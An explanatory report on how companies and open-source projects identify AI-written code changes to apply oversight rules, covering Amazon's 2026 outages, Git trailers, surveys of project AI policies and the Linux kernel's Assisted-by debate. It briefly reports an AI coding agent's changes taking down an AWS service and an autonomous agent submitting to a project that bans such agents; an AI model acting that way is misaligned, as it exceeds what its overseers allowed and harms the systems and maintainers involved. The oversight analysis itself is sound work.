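# Identifying AI-written code changes for oversight rules

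## Oversight rules that depend on who wrote the code

Before a software change goes into a product, someone other than its author usually reads it and automated tests run on it. On sensitive systems, a second or more senior engineer may also have to approve it. Until recently, these checks didn't depend on how the author had produced the change. As AI systems came to write much of the world's new code, some companies and open-source projects (whose source code anyone may read, reuse and offer changes to) began adding authorship-based rules, which apply only when AI wrote or helped write the change. Risk-based rules apply because of what a change could damage, whoever wrote it. An authorship-based rule can work only if someone can tell which changes AI wrote, usually before they go live.

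### Amazon in March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app went down for nearly six hours, which the company blamed on an erroneous "software code deployment". Its retail engineers met on 10 March to discuss a series of recent outages. A briefing note for the meeting, reported in the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" (widespread damage) and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to the newspaper, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, added that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. Ars Technica republished the article as *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026).

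Amazon denied that the rule existed. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the company told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes, that only one of the incidents was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. Amazon repeated this in a public statement, called reports of new approval requirements false, and noted that the Financial Times had already corrected some of its first assertions. According to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop as its retail website* (Roytburg, 2026), the Financial Times had seen two versions of the document, and the later one no longer mentioned AI-assisted changes. Roytburg also reports that CNBC had obtained a note in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for deployments to the most critical parts of the shop. The two accounts are consistent if the note proposed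 a rule that Amazon then dropped or never brought in, though that is a guess.

If the rule had been in force, someone at Amazon would have needed to know, for every change, the author's grade, whether AI had played a part, and whether that part was large enough to count. Personnel records supply the grade, but the rest is harder to establish. In the one AI-related incident that Amazon acknowledges, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If the engineer then made the change by hand, nothing in the change itself would show that AI was involved. Amazon could accurately say that the incident involved no AI-written code, though it would still be fair to call the change AI-assisted. A rule about AI-written code would therefore have missed this case, and a rule about AI-assisted changes would have covered it only if the engineer had mentioned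 the advice.

The same missing fact makes it hard to check Amazon's broader defence. In The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, a spokesperson stood by an earlier statement that the company had seen no compelling evidence that incidents were more common with AI tools. The Register noted that Amazon had given no data outsiders could use to check this. Comparing incident rates would require counting the changes AI contributed to, including those that caused no trouble.

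Other measures from the same months applied regardless of who or what wrote the code. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 of Amazon's most important retail systems, which required engineers to get two reviews and document their changes before deployment. A few months earlier, in December 2025, a cost calculator at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud arm, went down for 13 hours after engineers let Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro make changes to it, according to the Financial Times. Amazon blamed a misconfigured access role, which it said could have caused the same problem with any tool, and made peer review mandatory for access to production (the live systems that customers use). Engineers can apply these rules by checking whether a system is on a list or a task needs production access, without finding out how the code was written.

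Amazon's later guidance to its engineers also plays down the tools they use. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) published an internal memo on 27 October that asks teams to measure engineers by long-term outcomes. The memo acknowledges that Amazon has in some cases measured token usage (the amount of text an AI model processes) and adoption of AI tools, and describes such metrics as deeply flawed. They would also be little help in applying the rule reported in March, because a token count shows how heavily a team uses AI but not which changes the AI wrote.

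### How a change reaches the codebase, and what Git records

Most software projects keep their code in Git, a program that stores successive versions of a codebase. A developer first edits files on their own machine. They may type every line, accept suggestions from an AI model as they type, paste in a chatbot's answer, or hand the task to a coding agent, an AI system that edits files, runs tests and can make commits with little human input. A commit is one recorded set of changes, with an author, a date and a message. The developer then uploads one or more commits to a hosting platform such as GitHub and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge them into the project. Tests run, reviewers comment, and the developer may add more commits in response. If a maintainer (someone with the right to accept changes) is satisfied, they merge the commits into the codebase.

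Each Git commit holds a snapshot of the files, a pointer to the commit before it, a message, and a name, email address and date for both the author and whoever made the commit. Git takes the name and address from a setting on the developer's computer and does not check them. It has no field for how the code was made. If an agent writes a whole change and the developer commits it under their own name, the record has the same form as it would for a change typed by hand. Git supports cryptographic signatures, but a signature only ties the commit to whoever holds a certain key. People or their tools have to add provenance, the record of how a piece of code came to be, including who or what wrote it.

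Developers usually record AI involvement in a trailer, a structured line at the end of a commit message, such as Assisted-by or Co-authored-by followed by a name. Some coding agents add a Co-authored-by trailer naming themselves unless the developer turns this off. Trailers are plain text, so anyone can write one, leave it out or delete it before uploading. They can also be lost by accident, because many projects squash a pull request into a single commit when they merge it, and the new commit's message may not include the old trailers.

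The well-established Signed-off-by trailer records a sign-off, the contributor's statement that they have the right to submit the change. (In the reports about Amazon, "sign off" meant a senior colleague's approval.) In many projects the sign-off refers to the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short text that the Linux kernel project adopted in 2004. A contributor who signs off certifies one of three things: that they wrote the change, at least in part, and may submit it under the project's licence; that it builds on earlier work whose licence permits this; or that someone else who certified the same passed it to them and they have not altered it. They also accept that the contribution and their sign-off stay on public record. The certificate establishes who is responsible for the legal right to submit, but it doesn't mention tools, so a reviewer can't tell from a sign-off alone whether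 AI was used.

If a commit has no trailer, a reviewer has to judge from the change itself whether AI wrote it. A detector is a program that makes the same judgement. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 commits, and a detector flags 80 of those 100 and 45 of the 900 that people wrote. Its recall, the fraction of AI-written changes that it flags, is 80%. Its false positive rate, the fraction of human-written changes that it flags, is 5%. Its precision, the fraction of flagged changes that AI wrote, is 80 out of 125, or 64%. If AI had written half the commits, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 94%, so a precision figure means little without the share of commits that AI wrote.

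### Four kinds of authorship-based rule

Existing rules fall roughly into four kinds: disclosure, extra review, limits on autonomous agents, and bans. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) collects several hundred open-source policies, which include examples of these rules.

Disclosure rules require contributors who use AI to say so. Deno, which makes software for running JavaScript programs, requires this statement in the pull request description. Under its policy, there is no penalty for using AI, but maintainers will reject a pull request if they suspect undisclosed use.

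Extra-review rules allow AI-written changes but set additional requirements for them. The rule reported at Amazon would have required a more senior approver. One open-source project revised its policy to "require proof that AI-assisted PRs actually work" (PR means pull request). The reviewer needs to know about the AI before the review starts, so a label added after the merge is too late.

Limits on autonomous agents target changes that no person supervised. The project behind the code editor Zed refuses contributions from such agents. The project behind Vitest, a testing tool, labels pull requests and issues "maybe automated" if they seem to come entirely from AI, and closes them after three days unless a real person responds. This design is sensible because maintainers can observe whether a person is present without having to determine who wrote the code.

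Some projects, such as the programming language Zig, ban AI-written contributions outright. Enforcing a ban requires better information about who wrote the code than other oversight rules do, but contributors are likely to disclose less under a ban because anyone who breaks it has a strong reason to hide it.

### What 281 open-source policies require

Hora and colleagues published their survey in September 2026. They selected the 2,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars (a rough measure of popularity) that had at least 100 commits and some activity in 2026. They looked for rules on AI in dedicated policy files, contribution guidelines, and the configuration files that coding agents read, and found policies in 245 repositories. They added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, including the Linux kernel, the Apache Software Foundation and Zig, for a total of 281. The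 three researchers divided the policies among themselves and classified each along six dimensions. As a check, two of them independently classified the same 30 policies and agreed on 162 of 180 judgements (90%).

The search found a policy in only about one in eight of the 2,000 repositories, so the percentages describe projects that have chosen to write a rule. Of the 775 repositories with agent configuration files, the researchers read by hand only the 118 whose files contained the word "policy", so they may have missed some policies. All the repositories are open source, so the results cannot be carried over to a company like Amazon.

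For code contributions, 76.2% of the policies permit AI and 7.1% encourage it, a total of 83.3%. Another 14.9% forbid it, and a few give no guidance. An earlier study of 118 policies, by two of the same researchers, found that 78% were permissive. The two samples differ, so the rise is weak evidence of growing acceptance, but it does count against the common impression that open source is becoming less open to AI.

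Permission usually comes with conditions. About two thirds of the policies (67.3%) require a high level of human involvement, meaning that the contributor must understand, review or test the change, or be able to answer questions about it. Some policies (43.4%) hold the human contributor accountable for the result. A maintainer could set either condition for any contributor, with or without AI, and can check the first by asking about the code. Maintainers are stricter about conversation than about code, as 27.8% of policies forbid AI-written comments and discussion and 13.9% permit them.

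Disclosure is compulsory in 137 of the policies (48.8%). Another 4.6% state that it is not required, and the remaining 46.6% do not address it. The researchers counted 105 mentions of where to disclose, of which 64.7% are for the pull request description, 26.7% for the commit message, and a few for issue descriptions and comments. At least 32 of the 137 policies that require disclosure therefore do not specify where it should go. A pull request description is stored on the hosting platform and is not part of the Git history, so someone who copies the repository and later wants to know which commits involved AI will not find it there. At most 28 policies, a tenth of the sample, ask for disclosure in the commit message, where Git would keep it.

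Policies also differ on what to disclose. Of 122 stated requirements, 46% are for a description of how the contributor used AI, 32.8% for the name of the agent, 13% for the extent of use and 7.4% for the model version. Some projects set a threshold: Actual Budget, a personal finance program, asks for a note only if AI generated a "significant portion" of the work, and the game engine Godot presumes that changes under 15 lines are trivial. Projects also disagree on the format. Apache Kafka accepts a Co-authored-by trailer for AI, RustPython forbids that trailer and requires Assisted-by, and the Python library Requests tells contributors to remove AI co-author tags. A developer who leaves an agent on its default settings could therefore follow one project's rules and break another's. In a count of AI-written changes across projects, a missing trailer may mean that the contributor used no AI,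 forgot to add the trailer, or removed it because the project said to.

The policies also set out what maintainers will do about "AI slop", low-quality content that people produce in bulk with AI. Hora and colleagues counted 188 such countermeasures.

| Countermeasure | Count | Share of the 188 |
|---|---|---|
| Close the pull request with little or no review | 91 | 48.4% |
| Ban or block the user | 39 | 20.8% |
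| Refuse autonomous agents | 26 | 13.8% |
| Restrict new or outside contributors | 9 | 4.8% |
| Require approval before a pull request | 6 | 3.2% |
| Add instructions addressed to agents | 4 | 2.1% |
| Label the pull request | 4 | 2.1% |
| Limit the number of pull requests | 3 | 1.6% |
| Stop accepting pull requests | 3 | 1.6% |
| Denounce the user publicly | 3 | 1.6% |

Several of these penalties depend on how a contribution looks. The database rqlite may close any pull request that "appears to be 'AI slop'", and Apache Flink closes those that "look AI-generated without author refinement". A maintainer who enforces such a rule judges by eye whether AI wrote the code and, like an automated detector, can let polished AI work through or turn away a newcomer who wrote every line. The mistake does little harm if the contribution is plainly bad, because the maintainer would have refused it anyway,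 but it does more if the code is sound and the penalty is a ban.

Most of these rules are very new. Hora and colleagues tracked changes to 92 dedicated AI policy files from the 10,000 most popular repositories. Eight of the files dated from 2025 and the other 84 from 2026. Maintainers had already revised 51% of the 92 files at least once, and the median length of the revised files had grown from 45 lines to 50. Only 31 of the 196 commits to these files included a clear reason. The most common reasons were tighter quality control (8 commits) and clearer disclosure rules (7), while 3 commits aimed to restrict the use of AI. One of the disclosure commits was described as an attempt to "enhance AI contribution detection". The researchers leave for future work the question of whether contributors and maintainers follow the policies.

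### Five views on what to do

Supporters of declared labels would have contributors state their AI use, as the Linux kernel does with a trailer, because contributors are the most likely to know. Others prefer a tool record, which the coding tool writes automatically as it works, so that labeling doesn't depend on contributors' memory or honesty. A third group would use a detector to infer authorship from the code, which requires neither a contributor's disclosure nor a tool's record. Supporters of bans would refuse all AI-written contributions so that reviewers don't have to sort them. Advocates of risk-based rules would set the level of scrutiny by the damage a change could do, regardless of who wrote it, and hold the person who submits it responsible.

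## What counts as an AI-written change

Declared labels, tool records, detectors and bans all depend on a definition of "AI-written". A change that a person typed unaided, or that an agent produced alone, is easy to classify, but much code is now a mixture. Patterson, Wang and Faulkner (2026), who work at the bank Capital One, write in *HybridCodeAuthorship* that company codebases increasingly mix human and AI lines. They built a test set of Python files that interleave the two, because earlier test sets treated each piece of code as wholly human or wholly AI.

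### Cases between human and AI

With autocompletion, an AI model suggests the next words or lines as a developer types, and the developer presses a key to accept them. The same keypress can accept the rest of a variable name, which saves a few keystrokes, or a whole function that the AI wrote after a one-line comment. Suggestions come in every size between these two, so there is no natural point at which a change starts to count as AI-written.

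Code from a chatbot raises a similar problem, because developers use it in several ways. *Examining the Use and Impact of an AI Code Assistant* (2024) asked a company's developers who the author is when they paste the AI's code verbatim, paste it and then modify it, read it and write their own version, or implement an idea that the AI suggested. Git could record all four cases the same way.

Even when an agent wrote every line of a commit and a maintainer merged it unchanged, the person behind it may have typed one sentence, or may have written a detailed specification and rejected several attempts. Public data rarely show how much the person did. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), which follows agents' code after merging, puts GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Cursor into a single "human-supervised" group because its dataset does not record how person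 and agent worked together on each pull request. Some developers would also say the person is the author in either case. In *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025), a study of people who build software by describing it to an AI, participants attributed ownership to whoever set the intent and guided the process.

It is unclear how much a human must edit an agent's code before it counts as human-written. If the human edits the code before committing it, Git stores only the edited version. Edits during review can make an accurate label out of date, and they are common. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 45.1% of merged Claude Code pull requests underwent further changes.

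When an agent edits a human's code, line counts can overstate or understate the agent's contribution. Git shows a modified line as one deletion and one addition, so an agent that renames a variable throughout a file appears to have written every line it touched, although a person worked out the logic. An agent can also alter what the program does by changing a single character in a condition. The new code may be hard to identify later, because a model working inside an existing file inherits its naming and layout, as *From Tokens to Files* (2026) points out. The developers may not know either; the eight interviewed in *Choose Your Own Adventure* (Exarhakos, Cheng and Guo, 2026) had trouble telling AI-generated code from their own.

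A developer may also ask an AI for a design and then type the code themselves. The change is entirely human if measured by keystrokes, even though the AI made the main decisions. Similarly, an engineer acted on an AI tool's advice in the acknowledged AI-related incident at Amazon.

Finally, a developer may write the code and use AI only for the tests or the commit message. Neither alters how the product runs, but reviewers rely on both. A weak AI-written test can miss a bug in the developer's code, and an inaccurate message can mislead a reviewer about the purpose of the change. Such a change counts as AI-written if the rule covers everything the reviewer reads, but not if it covers only the product's code.

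People who have used AI in the same way can honestly disagree about who the author is. In an experiment in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 participants wrote code with ChatGPT. Two claimed sole authorship, 16 would have acknowledged ChatGPT or listed it as a secondary author, and 11 would have named it as co-author or primary author. On average, the participants considered 45% of the submitted code their own. Even a comparison group without AI averaged only 81%.

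### Units and thresholds

A usable definition of an AI-written change has to state the unit it applies to (a line, a commit or a pull request), which kinds of AI help count, and how much of that help makes the whole unit AI-written. Suppose a developer opens a pull request that adds 120 lines. They accepted 50 from autocompletion, an agent wrote 40, and they typed the other 30.

| Definition | Lines that count as AI | Share of the 120 | AI-written? |
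|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI use | 90 | 75% | Yes |
| More than half the lines from AI | 90 | 75% | Yes |
| More than half the lines from an agent | 40 | 33% | No |

Whether a change counts as AI-written also depends on the unit being classified, such as a commit or a pull request. Suppose the developer put the agent's 40 lines in one commit and the other 80 in a second. Under "more than half the lines from an agent", the first commit is AI-written, but the second commit and the pull request as a whole are not. If the maintainer squashes the two commits when merging, they become one commit that is 33% agent-written, and the number of AI-written commits falls from one to zero. Under "any AI use", it would fall from two to one. A reported AI share therefore means little without the definition used.

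Labeling larger units loses more detail. As Horikawa and colleagues note, a label on a pull request doesn't identify who wrote each commit in it. Under an "any AI use" rule, one accepted completion would be enough to label a pull request of thousands of lines. Counting line by line avoids this, but it still requires a rule for lines that both a person and an AI edited, and coding tools differ in how they count.

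### Where projects draw the line

*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes's earlier, smaller survey, covers 118 policies drawn in May 2026 from the 1,000 most-starred active GitHub repositories. Of these, 60 (51%) required disclosure and 88 (74%) required a human in the loop, meaning a person who oversees the contribution and answers for it. The disclosure figure is probably a little high, because the survey lists Electron, a toolkit for desktop apps, as requiring disclosure, when its policy only "encourages" it.

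The study also found that many disclosure rules apply above a threshold that they don't define. Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation sites, asks for a note if AI generated a "significant portion" of the code. Hugo, which builds websites, asks for disclosure when the AI-generated part is "substantial", and Oh My Zsh, which customises the command line, asks for it when the contributor used AI "meaningfully". By contrast, the database ClickHouse treats AI as a normal developer's tool and requires no disclosure, and ZeroClaw does not require contributors to declare a ratio of AI to human lines.

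Some projects are more specific. Linebender, a group of graphics projects written in Rust, requires contributors to disclose code they pasted from a chatbot, even if they adjusted it, and code they wrote by following an AI's plan. They must also disclose generated test files, but not the use of AI for debugging. Drupal, a system for building websites, defines "significant" by the kind of code involved. Coder's *AI Contribution Guidelines* use the whole pull request as the unit, while PX4's *AI Coding Assistants*, a page of rules for drone autopilot software, uses the commit. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* apply when a tool created a "meaningful amount" of a contribution. All five exempt some autocompletion.

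| Project | What the rule covers | Autocompletion that is exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Linebender | Generated code, pasted chat code, and code that follows an AI's plan | Single lines and small blocks of boilerplate (routine, repetitive code) |
| Drupal | Whole functions or classes, scaffolding, and long documentation | Single lines |
| Coder | Pull requests that are mostly AI-generated | Any, if the human is clearly the primary author |
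| PX4 | Commits with any AI content, including the message | "Classic editor autocomplete" |
| Linux kernel | A meaningful amount of tool-created content, including the change description | Identifiers, boilerplate and trivial patterns |

Linebender also has a rough test for when completion becomes generation. Rust statements usually end in a semicolon, so once a suggestion contains several semicolons, contributors should treat it as AI code. The test is easy to apply while typing but impossible afterwards, because a finished file doesn't show how many lines each suggestion added. PX4's exemption is less clear, but "classic" probably means the older kind of completion that uses no AI model.

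These rules give different answers for the 120-line change. PX4 would require a label based on the agent's lines alone. Drupal would require one if those lines, or the completions, included a whole function. Under Coder's guidelines, the answer depends on whether the 50 lines of completions count towards "most of the pull request".

The Community Health Toolkit, a project for healthcare software, asks contributors to disclose even help with debugging. Godot's *Pull request rules and guidelines* discouraged AI and prohibited contributions made entirely by it, but did not require contributors to disclose single-line completion. Godot (2026) then announced that it would prohibit AI from generating "substantial pieces of code" and permit only menial help such as code completion. The definition of "substantial" that Hora and colleagues quote depends on the amount and complexity of the code, the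 contributor's experience with Godot, the area of the codebase and the risk of merging. The same 40 lines could therefore be substantial from a newcomer but not from a veteran, so Godot's authorship-based rule also depends partly on risk.

PicoClaw, an open-source AI assistant, uses three levels instead of a threshold. Every pull request must carry one of them:

- **Fully AI-generated:** AI wrote the code, and the contributor reviewed and validated it.
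- **Mostly AI-generated:** AI produced the draft, and the contributor made significant modifications.
- **Mostly human-written:** the contributor led, and AI provided suggestions or nothing at all.

The third level combines code written without AI and code written with AI suggestions, so a reviewer can't use it to find changes that involved no AI. None of the three levels covers unreviewed AI code, which the project does not accept. The 120-line change could be "mostly AI-generated" by line count, or "mostly human-written" if the developer led the work and regards the completions as suggestions.

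Hora and colleagues describe two similar schemes. The one for the computer-vision library kornia separates human-written, AI-assisted and AI-generated work, and counts autocompletion as assistance. The one for the data-science library shap tells the agent Claude to record its own part as "autonomous", "assisted" or "advised". "Advised" covers guidance that a person then implements, so an AI design retyped by a person would fall under it in shap, but would probably pass as mostly human-written in PicoClaw.

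### The dispute over pull request 397

Pull request 397 to open-tv, an open-source media player, added 8,770 lines and changed 95 files. The maintainer closed it as likely AI-generated, but the contributor said they had used AI tools only for autocompletion. Horikawa and colleagues report that more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, and conclude that the available evidence does not show which account is correct.

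The commits carried no trailer or other signature from a coding agent, but such signatures are optional, so their absence is only weak evidence for the contributor. Even the "human" label in AIDev, a research dataset of pull requests, is unreliable, since 5.0% of the 6,618 pull requests with that label contained explicit signs of an agent. The size of the change is some evidence for the maintainer, since few people write 8,770 lines for one pull request. But a person can write that much over months, and size alone does not distinguish an agent's work from a long series of accepted code completions. Many users endorsed the maintainer's judgement, but like the maintainer, they had no record of how the contributor had worked.

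The two accounts could also both be true. If the contributor had accepted whole functions from an autocompletion tool, "only autocompletion" and, under a rule like Linebender's, "AI-generated" would both be accurate. A full record of the editing session could show which lines came from a tool and how long each suggestion was, but the project would still need a definition to decide whether the pull request was AI-written.

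### Whether the vagueness matters

A rule can work with a clear core and a vague edge, as long as people can settle doubtful cases with little effort. The Linux kernel's guidelines, for example, give cases on both sides of the boundary, such as a variable rename (exempt) and a file that an AI generated and a person cleaned up (covered), and tell contributors to assume the rules apply when in doubt. Some core cases can be decided without counting AI-written lines. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) describes one from February 2026, when an autonomous agent opened a pull request in matplotlib, a Python plotting library, and a maintainer closed it two days later under the project's ban on such agents.

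What happened at Bevy, a game engine, is evidence against this reply. Its maintainers voted to ban AI-generated contributions and later dropped the ban. Bevy's *AI Policy* explains that the simple cases, such as bad code from a newcomer who disclosed AI use, were "easily dealt with", but that reviewers kept having to decide doubtful ones on very little evidence. A sharper definition would have solved only part of the problem, because reviewers still would not have known how a contributor had worked. Bevy now permits some AI use in code and requires contributors to disclose all of it.

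The two cases suggest that a vague definition is tolerable when a mistake does little harm. A contributor who is unsure whether the kernel's rules apply loses a minute by writing a note. One whom Bevy wrongly suspects could lose the whole contribution and their standing in the project. Under a rule that requires a senior reviewer, the harm is somewhere between the two, since each doubtful change takes up an experienced engineer's time. If mixed authorship is as common in companies as Patterson and colleagues suggest, there could be many doubtful changes.

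The other reply is to replace the yes-or-no label with a graded one. This gives reviewers more information, and contributors don't have to call a mixed change wholly AI-written or wholly human-written. It also creates more boundaries to argue about, since a label with three levels has two boundaries instead of one. PicoClaw reduces the incentive to argue by attaching no stigma to any level, and kornia promises in its policy not to penalise anyone over the unclear line between assisted and generated. This works when the label is only there to inform reviewers, but a rule that requires an extra reviewer must still specify the level at which it applies, which brings back the yes-or-no question.

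A single scale also leaves out how closely a person supervised the work. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* treats supervision separately from who produced the content. It distinguishes AI that assists a human author, AI-generated content that a human reviews and submits, agents whose final submission a human must approve, and agents that act without meaningful approval of each action. According to the paper, merging these into one category is the most common source of policy error. Even a finer label omits detail, and *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* warns that "AI-assisted" can obscure a process in which agents take hundreds of actions and people accept only some of them.

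The Linux kernel project asks contributors to describe in words which tools they used and which parts of the contribution those tools affected. It tells them to expect more scrutiny the more a tool generated. A maintainer can act on such a description without a cutoff for what counts as AI-written, but a program that assigns reviewers would need a more structured answer.

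## The case for asking contributors to label AI use

The argument for declared labels starts from the fact that contributors usually know whether AI helped with a change, while others may have no way to tell. At a conference in June 2025, Linux kernel maintainer Sasha Levin described how he had used a large language model (LLM) to generate a change to the kernel. *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) reports that this surprised some developers, including the maintainer who had accepted the change. Kernel developers have argued about disclosure on public mailing lists ever since, and their messages contain most of the arguments for and against labels. Jonathan Corbet, who reported on the early debate for the news site LWN, also maintains the kernel's documentation and later had to decide whether to apply the disputed rule.

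### What supporters want from a label

Some reviewers want to know about AI use so they can decide how to review a patch (a change sent by email, which is how most kernel contributions arrive). Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), who maintains the stable kernel releases, wrote that he had no interest in statistics on AI use but needed a signal for "how do I review this patch". Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, said he used the same information to decide how to review a patch and how much priority to give it. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that Kroah-Hartman, as a contributor himself, used AI to look for faults in the kernel's file-sharing code, then submitted fixes with a note telling reviewers to verify everything independently.

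A label could also help a project trace problems years later. In the discussion of Levin (2025), *Add AI coding assistant configuration to Linux kernel*, Steven Rostedt argued that if several developers used the same agent and similar bugs appeared in their work, labels would show where else to look. Kees Cook had already done similar searches for security audits, looking for every commit by a certain set of authors. Without labels in the Git history, he would have to search the mailing-list archives as well, which he called doable but "very annoying". The project would also want labels if a court ruled that one model's output infringed copyright, so that it could list the commits that model had contributed to.

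Supporters also think that labels take little effort. A trailer is one line, and an agent can write it. Levin demonstrated this by asking Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to correct "dont" to "don't" in a kernel document and commit the result. The agent followed the rules file that Levin had put in the repository: it fixed the typo, added a trailer naming itself, and left the sign-off for a human. Contributors seem willing to cooperate too, at least when someone asks them. In a July 2026 message, Corbet wrote that many contributors break the rule because they don't know about it, and that those he had asked about the source of their work tended to apologise and add the trailer from then on. He was describing only contributors to the documentation, and only those he had chosen to ask.

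The last argument is about responsibility. Levin, quoted by Corbet, argued that the person who submits a patch answers for all of it because "AI doesn't send patches on its own - humans do". A label next to that person's sign-off shows that they vouched for the change knowing that AI had worked on it. Mark Brown added that contributors would use AI regardless of the rules, so the project should encourage them to be open about it.

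Contributors who email a patch can put an AI label in the commit message or in a note below a line of three dashes. Git discards the note when a maintainer applies the patch, so a label there is enough for the reviewer but not for anyone tracing a bug later. Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer, argued in 2025 for putting AI labels below the dashes. He said they mattered only during review and would be "just free advertising" for the companies that make the tools if they stayed in the permanent history. The same disagreement came up again a year later.

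### The rule that shipped with Linux 7.0

Levin's first draft, in July 2025, used Co-developed-by, a trailer that kernel developers already used for joint work. It fit poorly because each Co-developed-by trailer normally comes with a sign-off from the person it names, and Levin told AI agents in the same draft not to sign off. David Alan Gilbert proposed Generated-by instead, which would also have covered older tools such as Coccinelle, a program that makes the same edit across many files. David Hildenbrand and Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested Assisted-by, which credits the tool with help but not authorship and so doesn't call for a second sign-off.

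Other developers thought this was premature. Vlastimil Babka warned that merging instructions for AI tools before the project had agreed on rules for people would suggest that the kernel officially welcomed AI-written patches. Contributors were already unsure what to do. In November 2025 Jeff Layton, a filesystem developer, had used an AI tool on a repetitive change and did not know how to credit it, or whether he needed to. One colleague told him he didn't need to, provided he could defend the change as well as if he had written it himself. Corbet pointed him to the draft guidelines on tool-generated content, which exempted mechanical edits such as renaming a variable. Layton guessed that his change was exempt too. Dave Hansen, who wrote the draft, said it restated existing good practice and, in short, asked contributors to show their work and make their changes easy to review.

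Senior maintainers discussed the question at the Maintainers Summit, a small annual meeting, in Tokyo on 10 December 2025. According to LWN's account in *Leading items* (2025), Levin saw some consensus that a human must be accountable for every patch, that patches made purely by machine are not welcome, that maintainers may accept or refuse AI-generated work as they see fit, and that contributors should disclose their use of tools in some way. When Christian Brauner asked who in the room used LLMs for coding, about four people raised their hands. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said that problems with LLM-written kernel code were still hypothetical.

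The group agreed less on how contributors should disclose AI use. Torvalds saw no need for a special trailer and said that contributors could put the information in the text of the commit message. He wanted the project to encourage disclosure and see what worked, without hard rules. Ted Ts'o said that maintainers couldn't count on disclosure because some people might lie. Dan Williams replied that a rule would still make clear that the community valued transparency. Levin pointed out that AI tools read the documentation and would follow a rule written there. He said he would write a rule asking for an Assisted-by trailer but would not try to enforce it.

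Levin first put the text in the kernel's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. Corbet worried that such material would grow until it dominated a file meant for humans, so Levin moved it to a separate document and left a short notice in the README requiring AI assistants to read that document. Corbet said he would apply the patch if nobody objected, and later reported that nobody had. CNX Software's *Linux 7.0 Release* (2026) lists the document among the notable changes in that version, which came out in April 2026.

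The kernel's document, which is also called *AI Coding Assistants*, like the PX4 page, tells AI tools and their users to follow the normal development process and to keep all code compatible with the kernel's licence. It then sets two rules of different strength. AI agents "MUST NOT" add a Signed-off-by trailer, because only a human can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code, check the licensing, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. The rule on labels is softer. Contributions "should" include an Assisted-by trailer that gives the name of the agent, the version of the model, and any specialised analysis tools, but not everyday ones such as editors and compilers. The example in the document is:

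`Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse`

The only reason the document gives for the trailer is that it helps track AI's changing role in kernel development. That purpose is statistical, and reviewers such as Kroah-Hartman care about a different one. The document does not mention review or tracing bugs, so a contributor who looked there to learn what the label was for would not have found the main arguments for it.

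### The dispute of July 2026

That question came up within three months of the release. Jori Koolstra read the document and named the model in some clean-up commits, which by his own account set off the whole discussion. On 1 July Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, complained that the Git history had started to work as free advertising for AI companies, and asked what the project gained from such detail. He would have preferred to drop disclosure altogether, since in his experience few people outside the core contributors bothered with it. As a compromise, he proposed shortening the trailer to this:

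`Assisted-by: LLM`

He argued that reviewers would still know from that to take extra care, without the project recording which product the contributor had used. Corbet replied that, as he remembered, the original reason for naming the model was to let the project find the affected commits if a court ruled against a particular LLM, or if one turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw. He did not say whether either use would ever prove worthwhile.

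Others thought the trailer recorded the wrong fact. Hildenbrand (2026) supported the short version but wrote that the degree of use was "much more relevant" than the model. He argued that the label helps him no more than one naming the text editor if a developer tells an LLM exactly what to write and could have typed the same thing. He suggested adding a comment after the trailer, with examples ranging from a translated commit message to a patch whose author has "no clue" what any of it does. Under the rule in Linux 7.0, patches in both cases could have carried identical trailers.

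In response, Brauner proposed dropping the kernel-wide rule. Each subsystem, or part of the kernel, has its own maintainers and can publish its own requirements, so those who wanted detailed labels could ask for them. He doubted that anyone would enforce Hildenbrand's comments consistently across the kernel, and he did not want to chase contributors in his own area. Like Kicinski the year before, he asked why information that was mostly useful during review had to end up in the Git history.

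Layton turned this into a formal proposal the next day with a patch titled *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*. He argued that not everyone followed the rule, that the trailers were free advertising, and that it was unclear why the project wanted the data. Chuck Lever agreed that self-reporting, combined with a vague idea of what counts as using an LLM, made the labels "almost useless for real analysis", and said that he ignored them. Kroah-Hartman objected that the labels were already useful for many patches in his subsystems, and that if some people were not following the rule, the project should get them to. Lorenzo Stoakes sided with Kroah-Hartman, arguing that some information is better than none, even if the labels are flawed and "possibly very" incomplete.

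Lever and Stoakes can both be right, because they want the labels for different purposes. A reviewer can learn something from the label on a patch even if other contributors leave theirs out. An analyst who wants the AI-assisted share of kernel commits, or the bug rate of those commits, needs to know how many AI-assisted commits are unlabelled and whether they differ from the labelled ones. The evidence that labels help reviewers is still thin, because it comes from a few maintainers describing their own habits.

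Almost nobody defended the requirement to name the model. Ts'o said that some developers test unreleased models whose names are not public, and Kroah-Hartman knew of companies that forbid their staff to name the model. Mauro Carvalho Chehab went further and saw no difference between crediting an LLM and crediting a compiler or a search engine. He wanted only a proper patch that met his review criteria. He thought that careless AI-written patches were usually easy to recognise, and that an automated reviewer could flag them more reliably than contributors would.

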